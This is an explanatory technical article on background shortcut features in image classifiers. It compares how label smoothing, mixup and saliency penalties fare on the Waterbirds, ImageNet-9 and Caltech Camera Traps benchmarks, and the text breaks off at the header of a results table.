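# Label smoothing, mixup and saliency penalties against shortcut features in image classifiers

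## Shortcut features and background-swapped test sets

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns from labelled images, and any pattern that tends to accompany a label in those images can influence its output. A *core feature* is a pattern that belongs to the labelled object itself, such as the shape of a beak. A *shortcut feature*, often called a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training images but does not determine it. The most familiar example is the background. A classifier that relies on water in the background to recognise gulls can score very well on pictures that resemble its training images but fail on a gull photographed in a wood.

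Some of the many remedies researchers have tried change only how the network is trained. Label smoothing softens the training labels, mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and a saliency penalty discourages sensitivity to pixels outside the object. Testing whether any of these works requires images that break the usual link between background and label. The direct comparisons use ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and Caltech Camera Traps, which break this link in different ways and so do not measure quite the same thing.

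### Why ordinary training rewards the background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water and landbirds nearly always in a forest. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) breaks down its 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule that answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise classifies 4,555 of these images (95%) correctly without using any pixels of the bird.

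A network arrives at its answer through numbers. For each class k it computes a *logit* zₖ, which can take any value, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The *cross-entropy* loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Ordinary training, which papers usually call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over the training images.

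A calculation with made-up logits shows how a shortcut can lower the average loss. Suppose the bird alone puts the logit of the right class 1 above that of the wrong one. Softmax then gives the right class a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 on every image. Now let the background add 2 to the logit of whichever class usually goes with it. On the 95% of images with the usual pairing, the lead grows to 3 and the loss falls to 0.05. On the other 5%, the right class falls 1 behind, so the prediction is wrong and the loss rises to 1.31. The average still drops from 0.31 to 0.11. The network has improved by the measure that training minimises, although it now misclassifies every waterbird on land. Adding the effects of bird and background in this way is fairly realistic. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*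 that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone.

Large networks can escape this trade-off on the training images, but not on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, until it classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its *in-distribution* accuracy, meaning accuracy on new images in the same proportions as the training set, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four pairings was 60.0%. The network had presumably fitted the exceptions using details specific to those few images, which don't help it classify other waterbirds on land. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test images drawn from a different distribution than the training images, here mainly images with other backgrounds.

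A *regulariser* is a change to training, often an extra term in the loss, that trades some fit to the training images for better accuracy on new ones. A classic example is *weight decay*, a penalty of strength β on the squared size of the network's weights. Sagawa and colleagues raised β from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the worst pairing fell to 21.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 95.7%, even though a stronger penalty might have been expected to reduce memorising and so help the rare pairings. When a network can no longer fit every image, it fits poorly those that contribute least to the average loss, much as in the calculation above. The same penalty did help, with 84.6% accuracy on the worst pairing, once they replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group, an objective called group distributionally robust optimisation. So a regulariser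 that doesn't specifically target backgrounds can raise or lower accuracy on the worst pairing, depending on the rest of the objective.

A network that relies on the background can still learn to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the images had the usual pairing of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst pairing was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. When the same networks were tested on birds against plain grey, the worst result for each was about 94%, even for the one trained only on the usual pairings. The networks had learned the core feature but gave the background too much weight when both were present. All of them started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, so some knowledge of birds may have come from there. On other datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues report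 similar results without pre-training. One of these used pictures made by stacking a simple digit above a harder image, and there the core feature became hard to recover when the shortcut was both perfectly reliable and much simpler.

### How ImageNet-9 separates object and background

Waterbirds has two classes and two kinds of background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers trained on ImageNet use backgrounds. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, following the hierarchy of the WordNet dictionary: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They did this because too few images of any single ImageNet class came with the bounding boxes that the method needs. Each of the nine classes has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

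To swap backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues kept images with exactly one annotated box around the object, then used the GrabCut algorithm to trace the object and cut it out. To make an object-free background, they took the largest rectangular strip of an image outside the box and tiled it across the whole picture. They avoided filling the hole left by the object with a generative network because it might have learned, for instance, that a gap on a flower usually contains an insect. They then pasted the object onto the tiled background of another image. For the test sets, they also checked the results by hand and removed bad cut-outs.

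From the same base images they made eight versions:

| Version | Object | Background | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | ordinary accuracy |
| Mixed-Same | pasted | another image of the same class | control for pasting |
| Mixed-Rand | pasted | an image of a random class | background without information about the label |
| Mixed-Next | pasted | an image of the next class in the list | background that always suggests one particular wrong class |
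| Only-FG | kept | black | object alone |
| No-FG | black silhouette | kept | background plus the object's outline |
| Only-BG-B | black box | kept | background plus the size of the box |
| Only-BG-T | covered with background tiles | kept | background alone, as far as possible |

A network trained on the nine classes predicts one of them directly. For a network with ImageNet's 1,000 outputs, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) sums the softmax probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each of the nine.

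The *background gap* measures background use as Mixed-Same accuracy minus Mixed-Rand accuracy. Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would be misleading, because pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a fringe of the old background, which may cause errors whatever the new background shows. Mixed-Same images have the same defects, but their backgrounds still fit the label. A ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on the Original images scored 85.95% on Original, 73.80% on Mixed-Same and 53.58% on Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell by 32 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, but 12 of those points were already lost on Mixed-Same. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2%, 82.3% and 76.3%, so most of its drop came from the pasting and only 6.0 points came from the background's class.

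### Background gaps under different training

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data and tested it on all of them. They also used a larger set, IN-9L, which contains every ImageNet image of the nine classes, boxed or not, and is about four times the size. These are their accuracies in per cent for six of the training sets, with the gap worked out from them:

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
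|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 20.22 |
| IN-9L | 96.32 | 89.90 | 75.60 | 14.30 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.01 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 23.04 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.23 | 71.33 | 71.53 | −0.20 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.32 | 48.49 | 53.28 | −4.79 |
| Only-FG | 54.62 | 47.63 | 35.88 | 11.75 |

Training on Mixed-Rand all but closes the gap, leaving a difference of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero with 4,050 test images. Compared with the network trained on Original, accuracy rises by 18 points on Mixed-Rand and by 22 on Mixed-Next. The training also seems to lower accuracy on Original images by nearly 13 points. Most of this drop probably comes from training on cut-outs rather than from losing background information, since a network trained on Mixed-Same, where objects are pasted onto *matching* backgrounds, also loses 11 points on Original images. Randomising the background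 probably accounts for less than 2 points.

Mixed-Next training images also have every background swapped, but in a fixed pattern. The network learns this pattern, as shown by its 78% accuracy on Mixed-Next test images and its lower accuracy on Mixed-Same than on Mixed-Rand. Swapping backgrounds removes a shortcut only if the new backgrounds are independent of the label. The Only-FG row shows why a gap should always be read alongside accuracy. Its 11.75-point gap looks better than the 14.30 of IN-9L, but the network classifies barely a third of Mixed-Rand images correctly.

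Of the methods Xiao and colleagues tried on ImageNet-9, randomising the backgrounds reduced the gap by far the most. They also split the nine classes into 144 finer ones, hoping to make the network rely on the object. This cut the gap by 2.3 points, to 13.3, but lowered accuracy on Original. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from slightly perturbed images designed to fool it, did not help. Varying the amount of training data sixteenfold barely changed the gap. That result does not quite fit with the drop from 20.22 to 14.30 in the table, though the two experiments used different learning rates and slightly different classes. Pre-training on all of ImageNet worked better than these three approaches. Pre-trained networks had gaps of 6 to 14 points, against roughly 13 to 22 for networks trained on IN-9L, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference.

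In the same paper, networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50% of Original images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. For about 35% of the test images, the network trained on Original needed the background to answer correctly. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network output the background's class. More accurate ImageNet models also did better on background-only images, but their accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose faster, so the gap shrank.

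That progress has continued unevenly since 2020. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points for two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The paper's own network, which first selects the image patches that seem to belong to the object and then classifies from those patches only, has a gap of 2.4. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three image encoders trained on pictures with captions. All three lose 17 to 19 points from Original to Mixed-Rand and 6 to 7 from Original to Mixed-Same, so their background gaps are 11 to 12 points. In that experiment a new final layer learned the nine classes from images with intact backgrounds, and the findings of Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such a layer would put some weight on the background. Even so, newer networks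 clearly still use the shortcut. On a different set of out-of-context images with 1,000 classes, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) finds that all 35 models tested classify backgrounds alone at better than chance, though chance is only 0.1%.

### Waterbirds: flipped backgrounds and the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by using hand-drawn outlines to cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds were oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird got its usual background and 5% got the other. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and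 on water, because a 95/5 split would have left too few exceptions for a reliable measurement.

Because of this balance, half the birds in the test set appear on mismatched backgrounds, so a plain average would not reflect the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the four pairings of bird and background by their share of the training set. This makes their average accuracy an in-distribution figure, in which waterbirds on land have a weight of just over 1%. Roder and Schweighofer report the unweighted average because they also train on data in which every bird matches its background, where the weights would make no sense.

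Two different measures deal with the exceptions. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, split the test set into halves of 2,897 images, "Original" with the usual pairings and "Flip" with the reversed ones. Accuracy on Flip pools landbirds on water with waterbirds on land. *Worst-group accuracy* keeps all four pairings apart and takes the lowest:

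worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on g)

The worst group is typically a *minority group*, one whose training images break the usual pairing. Accuracy on Flip and worst-group accuracy can differ widely because landbirds far outnumber waterbirds. Suppose a network correctly classifies 85% of landbirds on water but only 60% of waterbirds on land. If landbirds make up 77% of the flipped images, as they do of the training set, its accuracy on Flip is about 79%, and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. A method could gain several points on Flip by improving on landbirds alone, so Flip results and worst-group results do not belong in one ranking.

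Worst-group results from different papers aren't directly comparable either. For the same architecture, pre-training and ordinary objective, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, or 63.7% after a wider search over settings, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8% and Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9%. These baselines differ by almost 15 points, which is more than many proposed methods claim as an improvement. Part of the difference may come from how each team decides when to stop training and which settings to keep. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a balanced validation set makes that choice much easier than it would be in practice, because someone with naturally skewed data would have only a handful of exceptions to tune on.

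A worst-group score covers only the groups that somebody has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species within the minority group without changing the backgrounds. Most of the methods it compares lose worst-group accuracy, and PDE, which was slightly ahead on the standard test, drops by about 34.7%. The paper also runs its comparison on a version of Waterbirds that corrects mislabeled birds in the standard version.

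### Caltech Camera Traps: new locations

Both collections above are artificial. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) instead uses pictures from camera traps, where the background changes naturally from one location to another. Biologists leave each camera in one spot to photograph passing animals, so each location supplies hundreds of pictures with nearly the same background. A network can then learn to associate a particular rock and bush with coyotes.

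Their set, Caltech Camera Traps-20, has 57,868 images of 15 animal classes from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They randomly chose nine locations for testing and one for validation, and kept all ten out of training; they call these *trans* locations. The other ten, the *cis* locations, supply the 13,553 training images, taken on even days, and 15,827 test images, taken on odd days. Alternating the days keeps season and vegetation similar between training and test. The 23,275 test images from *trans* locations show the same species in the same region, against backgrounds the network has not seen.

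An Inception-v3, a convolutional network of the same generation as ResNet-50, had an error rate of 19.06% at seen locations and 41.04% at unseen ones. Beery and colleagues then cropped each picture to a box around the animal and trained again, and the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved both error rates, but the error at unseen locations was still more than twice that at seen ones. Some scenery remains inside each box, so the background could still have an effect, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cameras also differ in their flash and their distance from the trail, and Beery and colleagues list poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, occlusion, camouflage and odd perspectives among the difficulties of the data. Their detectors and classifiers handled such difficulties better at locations seen in training.

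A method that helps at unseen camera locations may have made the network less dependent on the background or better at recognising a dim, half-hidden bobcat, and the test cannot separate these effects. The test does reflect a real problem, which *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a Japanese camera-trap benchmark, still describes as central to the field. Because the animals are very unevenly distributed, Chang and colleagues score this collection by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a random image of a species gets a higher score for that species than a random image of another. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with accuracies on other sets.

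### Shortcuts that a background swap leaves in place

Swapping the background leaves the object's pixels unchanged, so any shortcut within the object remains. If every vehicle in a training set were red, a network could classify vehicles by colour, and its background gap might be zero even though it failed on blue cars. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for colour and texture. Their approach assumes that core and shortcut features occupy different pixels. When they share pixels, someone has to know what the shortcut is before building images that break it.

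Size and pose stay fixed as well. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses ImageNet-9 this way, pairing a Mixed-Same image with a Mixed-Rand image only if the object has the same pixels, position and scale in both. This isolates the effect of the background, but it can't show how a classifier handles a fish that is nearer, smaller or upside down. Size is itself a usable cue, because insects and vehicles tend to fill different amounts of the frame. Xiao and colleagues noticed this when a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the background-only images, twice the rate of guessing. The network was evidently using the size of the box that covered the object. Testing pose requires other test sets, such as ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unfamiliar angles as well as in front of unusual backgrounds. Camera-trap images also vary in object size, light and viewpoint, but these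 all change together with the location, so a fall in accuracy can't be traced to just one of them.

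## How label smoothing, mixup and saliency penalties change training

Ordinary training encourages a network to use the background whenever doing so lowers the average cross-entropy. Label smoothing, mixup and saliency penalties change the loss calculation in different ways, and only the saliency penalty uses information about where the object is.

All three build on the ordinary training step. In a forward pass, the network computes class probabilities for a small batch of images. A backward pass then works out how the loss would change with each weight, and an optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The backward pass begins at the logits, where the derivative of the cross-entropy is simple:

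∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

Here pₖ is the network's probability for class k and qₖ is the target. In ordinary training the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

### Label smoothing

With a target of exactly 1, the loss can always fall a little further if the logit of the true class grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced the Inception-v3 network that Beery and colleagues later tried on camera traps, gives two reasons to worry about this. A network that assigns full probability to every training label may not generalise, and very large differences between logits make it slow to adapt. The proposed remedy is to move a share ε of the target from the true class to all K classes equally:

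qₖ = 1 − ε + ε/K for the true class

qₖ = ε/K for every other class

Label smoothing has the same effect, on average, as replacing each label, with probability ε, by a random one. The random label is sometimes the true class, so with 9 classes and ε = 0.1 the true class has a target of 0.911 rather than 0.9, and each other class has a target of 0.011.

The loss is now −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, which is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets. At that minimum, the true class is 82 times as probable as any other, so its logit is higher by ln 82, or about 4.4. Some papers divide ε among the wrong classes only. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses this version, which would give a difference of ln 72, or about 4.3. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, both versions give about 9.1.

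Suppose a network is given an ImageNet-9 image of a bird and its bird logit is 6 above each of the other eight, which gives bird a probability of 0.981. In ordinary training, the loss derivative with respect to that logit is 0.981 − 1 = −0.019, so a gradient step raises the logit further. With smoothed targets (ε = 0.1), the derivative is 0.981 − 0.911 = 0.07, so the step lowers the bird logit and slightly raises the other eight. "Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" reports that smoothing with the same ε reduced error on ImageNet by about 0.2 percentage points.

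Label smoothing changes the target in the same way for every image, whatever the background, so it penalises a large lead whether a shortcut or a core feature produces it. In the made-up calculation from the previous section, the bird alone gave the right class a lead of 1, and the background changed this to 3 on 95% of the images and to −1 on the rest. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.36 for the bird alone and 0.25 on average once the network also uses the background. Using the background therefore still lowers the loss, but by 0.11 instead of the 0.20 without smoothing. For a core feature that raised the lead from 1 to 3 on *every* image, smoothing would shrink the benefit by about as much, from 0.26 to 0.16.

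In a real network, smoothing might stop the background from gaining ever more weight, but it might also remove a reason to learn the bird properly. In the two-class example, the ideal logit lead is ln 19, about 2.9. Once bird and background together produce that lead, a better bird detector no longer lowers the loss on images with the usual pairing, though without smoothing it would still lower it slightly.

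### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, started from a different weakness of ordinary training, which checks the network only at the training images and so allows a large network to memorise them. They proposed training on weighted averages of two randomly chosen images:

x̃ = t·xᵢ + (1 − t)·xⱼ

ỹ = t·yᵢ + (1 − t)·yⱼ

x stands for the pixel values of an image and y for its list of targets. The weight t comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. At α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the draws give one of the images more than 90% of the weight, and as α approaches 0, mixup becomes ordinary training. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped, while large values made the network fit the data poorly. With α = 0.2 and 200 passes through the data, a ResNet-50 had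 an error of 22.1%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary training.

Mixup takes only a few lines of code and adds negligible computation. The program draws t, pairs each image in the batch with a random partner, averages the images and their targets with weight t, and takes an ordinary training step on the result.

Mixing a waterbird on water with a landbird on land at t = 0.7 produces an image of two transparent birds over a lake with a forest faintly visible in it. Its target is 0.7 for waterbird and 0.3 for landbird. A network that used only the background could estimate the share of water, output 0.7 for waterbird, and reach the lowest possible loss for this target, 0.61. A network that used only the birds could do equally well. Mixup combines the objects, backgrounds and labels in the same proportion, so the background predicts the mixed label as well as it predicted the original ones.

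In a mixed image, the background predicts the target as well as the birds do unless the pair includes an exception, meaning a bird on the other kind's usual background. For example, if a waterbird on land has weight 0.7 and a landbird on land has weight 0.3, the background is all land but the target for waterbird is still 0.7. In the Waterbirds training set, about 3.4% of random pairs combine different kinds of bird on the same kind of background, so the mixing weight can be inferred only from the birds. Roughly 90% of pairs contain no exception. Unless someone chooses the pairs deliberately, exceptions still make up 5% of the training data when counted by mixing weight, the same share as without mixup.

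Mixup may also make those exceptions harder to memorise. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. After ordinary training, the network reproduced nearly all of the corrupted labels. With mixup at α = 8, its predictions differed from 86% of them, and its final test error was 6.4%, compared with 16.6% after ordinary training. For a network that relies on the background, a waterbird in a forest is somewhat like a mislabelled image. If the network can't memorise the image, it might have to learn to recognise the bird, or it might keep misclassifying the image. Either effect would probably be weaker with the much smaller α that worked on ImageNet.

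Mixup is closely related to the other two methods, though their formulas look different. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) rewrites mixup as ordinary training on altered data, where every image and target is moved towards its training-set average and then randomly perturbed. Moving the targets towards their average is a form of label smoothing. The perturbations act approximately as a penalty on the network and on its derivatives, which measure how sharply its output changes with its input. *MixupE* (2022) extends this analysis to derivatives of all orders along particular directions. Because mixup blends whole images, this implicit penalty applies to both object and background. A saliency penalty also acts on derivatives, but only outside the object.

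*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which mixup changes the best solution. A single input x is either −1 or 1, and the positive label occurs a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. The model is p = σ(b + wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Ordinary training matches both frequencies with b = 0 and w = ln 3. At x = 0.5, this solution gives 0.634, but the average mixup target is 0.625, on the straight line between the two frequencies. Mixup therefore favours a slightly smaller w. If x is the background, this reduces its influence, but only by about 1% when both values of x are equally common. With two competing features, mixup may even increase the shortcut's influence. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves that, in linear models, both mixup and label smoothing can favour the feature that varies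 less.

### Saliency penalties and their variants

A saliency map shows how much each pixel matters to a network's output. The simplest kind is the *input gradient*, the derivative of some number s that the network computes, such as a logit, with respect to each pixel value xⱼ. If ∂s/∂xⱼ is 3, then brightening pixel j by 0.01 raises s by about 0.03. A *mask* records where the object is, with mⱼ = 1 for pixels inside it and mⱼ = 0 for pixels outside. In its basic form, the penalty adds up the squared gradients outside the object:

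penalty = λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) (∂s/∂xⱼ)²

With a saliency penalty, the network still receives the whole picture, so a mask with slightly wrong edges does not erase part of the object. The penalty only increases the training loss when the network relies on some pixels.

Drucker and Le Cun (1992) penalised input gradients over the whole input to improve generalisation. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, restricted the penalty to the parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant. In their method, usually abbreviated to RRR, s is the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes, Σₖ log pₖ. They report that log-probabilities worked best, and that summing over all classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

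*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) presents a penalty designed for medical scans, with a mask around the tumour or other lesion. In this penalty, s is either the logit of the diseased class or the contrast, which is the absolute difference between the diseased and healthy logits. The paper favours the contrast because a pixel that raises both logits equally does not help the network tell the classes apart. Its formula uses the length of the masked gradient instead of the squared length.

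In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) define GradMask for two classes only. ImageNet-9 has nine classes, so there is no single contrast to penalise. For this and their other datasets, Chang and colleagues average the squared gradient of the true class's logit over the background pixels, because they found that the RRR sum performed poorly. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) differentiate the cross-entropy loss instead of a logit, and their masks can take values between 0 and 1.

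The choice of s affects which images the penalty acts on. Consider again a two-class linear model in which the bird adds or subtracts 1 from the lead of *waterbird* over *landbird*, and the background adds or subtracts 2. The derivative of the lead with respect to the background is 2 on every image. If the two logits share the lead equally, these are the squared gradients before multiplication by λ:

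| Quantity differentiated | Used by | Waterbird on water (lead 3) | Waterbird on land (lead −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between the logits | Simpson and colleagues (here squared) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| True-class logit | Chang and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Summed log-probabilities | Ross and colleagues | 3.28 | 0.85 |
| Loss | Singla and colleagues | 0.009 | 2.14 |

When the penalty is applied to the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, the gradient of the lead is multiplied by a factor of size |1 − 2p|, where p is the probability of the true class. The penalty is therefore strong when the network is confident and vanishes when it is undecided. When the penalty is applied to the gradient of the loss, the factor is 1 − p, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right. The loss-gradient penalty acts on every image early in training, but mainly on the exceptions once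 the network has fitted the usual pairings. In a dataset without exceptions, it would then have very little effect, however much the network relied on the background.

### The second backward pass

A saliency penalty makes each training step use more computation and memory. After the usual forward pass, the program runs a backward pass to the pixels to obtain the input gradient and computes the penalty from it. It then computes how the penalty changes with each weight, which means differentiating a derivative. This requires a second backward pass through the calculations of the first, so the program has to keep those calculations in memory.

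Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, measured how RRR affects training speed and memory use on batches of 16 images of 224 by 224 pixels. A ResNet-18 slowed from 38.5 to 12.5 training steps per second, and its memory use rose from 2.5 to 3.2 gigabytes. The older VGG-16 network slowed from 12.1 to 2.6 steps per second, and its memory use rose from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. Their own method, which penalises the activations of intermediate layers in the marked region, avoids second derivatives and ran at nearly the speed of ordinary training.

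The strength λ is also hard to choose. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, but if the validation images contain the same shortcut, this favours a λ that lets the network keep using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In their tests, a λ off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger one reduced accuracy to chance. The best value depends on how a method defines s and whether it sums or averages over pixels, so values of λ from different papers can't be compared directly.

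### Linear models and deep networks

For a linear model, it is easy to see what a saliency penalty does. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels:

zₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ

The derivative of zₖ with respect to pixel j is simply the weight wₖⱼ. For an image of class y, the penalty on the true-class logit is therefore

λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) wᵧⱼ²

This penalty is weight decay applied only to the background pixels, whereas ordinary weight decay would also shrink the weights on the bird. If λ is very large, the background weights shrink to nearly zero, so the background has almost no influence on the output for any image, including images with backgrounds that never occurred in training. Penalising the contrast between two logits works the same way, except that it shrinks the difference between their weights.

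A linear model has one weight per class for each pixel, but objects do not always occupy the same pixels. Averaged over the images of a class, the saliency penalty on each pixel is proportional to how often that pixel lies outside the object. A pixel near the centre, where photographers tend to put the animal, therefore gets a lighter penalty than one in a corner. The model cannot treat that central pixel as part of a bird in one image and as water in another.

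A deep network can make that distinction, but its input gradient changes from image to image, so a small gradient at the training images no longer guarantees that its output is independent of the background. Suppose b is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the network adds 2·tanh(10b) to the lead of *waterbird*. The slope of this function is less than a millionth at both values, so the penalty is almost zero. Yet changing the background from water to land lowers the lead by 4. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, and swapping the background is a large change.

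*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) analyses this problem for a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model. Heo, Piratla and colleagues force the model's derivative with respect to the shortcut feature to be zero at every training point, and prove a lower bound on how much the output can still change when the shortcut changes. The bound is small only if the model is very smooth overall. They also show the effect with a three-layer network on two-dimensional data, where the vertical coordinate is the feature to ignore. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the line between the classes is nearly vertical at each training point but curves in between. With strong weight decay, the whole line becomes nearly vertical.

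Strong smoothing also limits how sharply the network can respond to the object. The drop that Sagawa and colleagues saw on the worst Waterbirds pairing under strong weight decay is a reason for caution, although they used no saliency penalty. Heo and colleagues propose disturbing the irrelevant pixels during training and requiring the network to classify the disturbed images correctly. This tests larger changes than the gradient does, but it becomes harder as the number of irrelevant pixels grows, because training can cover only a few of the possible disturbances. They obtained their best results by combining this method with a gradient penalty.

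The network can also reduce a penalty on its logits' gradients without changing which features it relies on. If it halves all its logits, the squared gradients fall to a quarter, both inside and outside the object. The predicted classes stay the same, but the confidence drops. The cross-entropy term discourages this, but with a large λ the penalty may act partly as a general limit on confidence, much like label smoothing. A lower penalty during training is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped using the background, and testing on images with swapped backgrounds is a more direct check.

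### Labels, masks and boxes

Label smoothing and mixup need no annotation beyond the class labels, and each adds one setting, ε for label smoothing and α for mixup. A saliency penalty also requires the object's location in at least some of the training images. Outlines mark it most precisely. Bounding boxes are quicker to draw, but each box also contains some background, which the network can use without penalty. The network doesn't need outlines or boxes at test time.

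The penalty is zero for images without a mask, so only some images need one. In a toy task with images of 5 by 5 pixels, Ross and colleagues could switch the network from one rule to another with about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every batch included annotated images, 50 were enough. Photographs vary far more, so these numbers are unlikely to apply to them.

Singla and colleagues made more than a million soft masks for ImageNet without drawing outlines by hand. They took the five features most predictive of each class in a trained network, 5,000 class-feature pairs in all, and had five crowd workers judge whether each feature belonged to the object. They then used maps of where the network detected these features as the masks. The maps often cover only part of the object, such as an animal's head but not its body, and the penalty then treats the rest of the object as background.

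## The three regularisers compared on ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and camera traps

Chang and colleagues trained the same type of network with label smoothing, with mixup and with a saliency penalty, on ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and Caltech Camera Traps. They used the three regularisers as baselines for their own methods, which add copies of the training images with the object removed or the background replaced. They point out that mixup and label smoothing have purposes other than countering shortcuts, but both often improve ordinary test accuracy.

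### Networks, settings and validation images

Chang and colleagues used BiT-S-R50x1, a variant of ResNet-50, and ran every method with three random seeds. They started from pre-trained weights on Waterbirds and trained from scratch on the other two datasets. Training lasted at most 25 epochs on ImageNet-9, 40 on Waterbirds and 50 on the camera traps. Weight decay was 0.0001 on the first two datasets and zero on the camera traps. They used 16-bit numbers to save time and were surprised to find that this was crucial for good accuracy on Waterbirds. If such a detail matters that much, small differences between methods might not reappear in another team's code.

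For the saliency penalty they tried powers of ten for λ, from 0.0001 to 1,000. For mixup they tried α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and for label smoothing ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Their main results give one value per method and dataset, but they do not state how they chose it. Trying more values gave the saliency penalty more chances to score well by luck. If all the values of a setting performed equally well and the choice depended on test scores, luck alone would put the best of eight averages about 1.4 standard errors above a typical one, and the best of three about 0.8 above.

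They also used early stopping, which ends training when results on validation images no longer improve, so its effect depends on those images. For Waterbirds, *SAGE* (2026) lists 467 validation landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Half of these birds are not on their usual background, so stopping or tuning on these images would favour networks that rely less on the background.

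On the camera traps, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The 3,484 validation images that Chang and colleagues mention come from the training locations. Beery and colleagues had also set aside 1,725 images from an unseen location, and in each experiment they saved one network for seen locations and another for unseen ones. For ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues describe only training and test images, so it is unclear what they used to decide when to stop training.

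### Accuracy with each regulariser

These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds figures are accuracies and the camera-trap figures are AUC, all in per cent. The background gaps are calculated from the averages.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Saliency penalty | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
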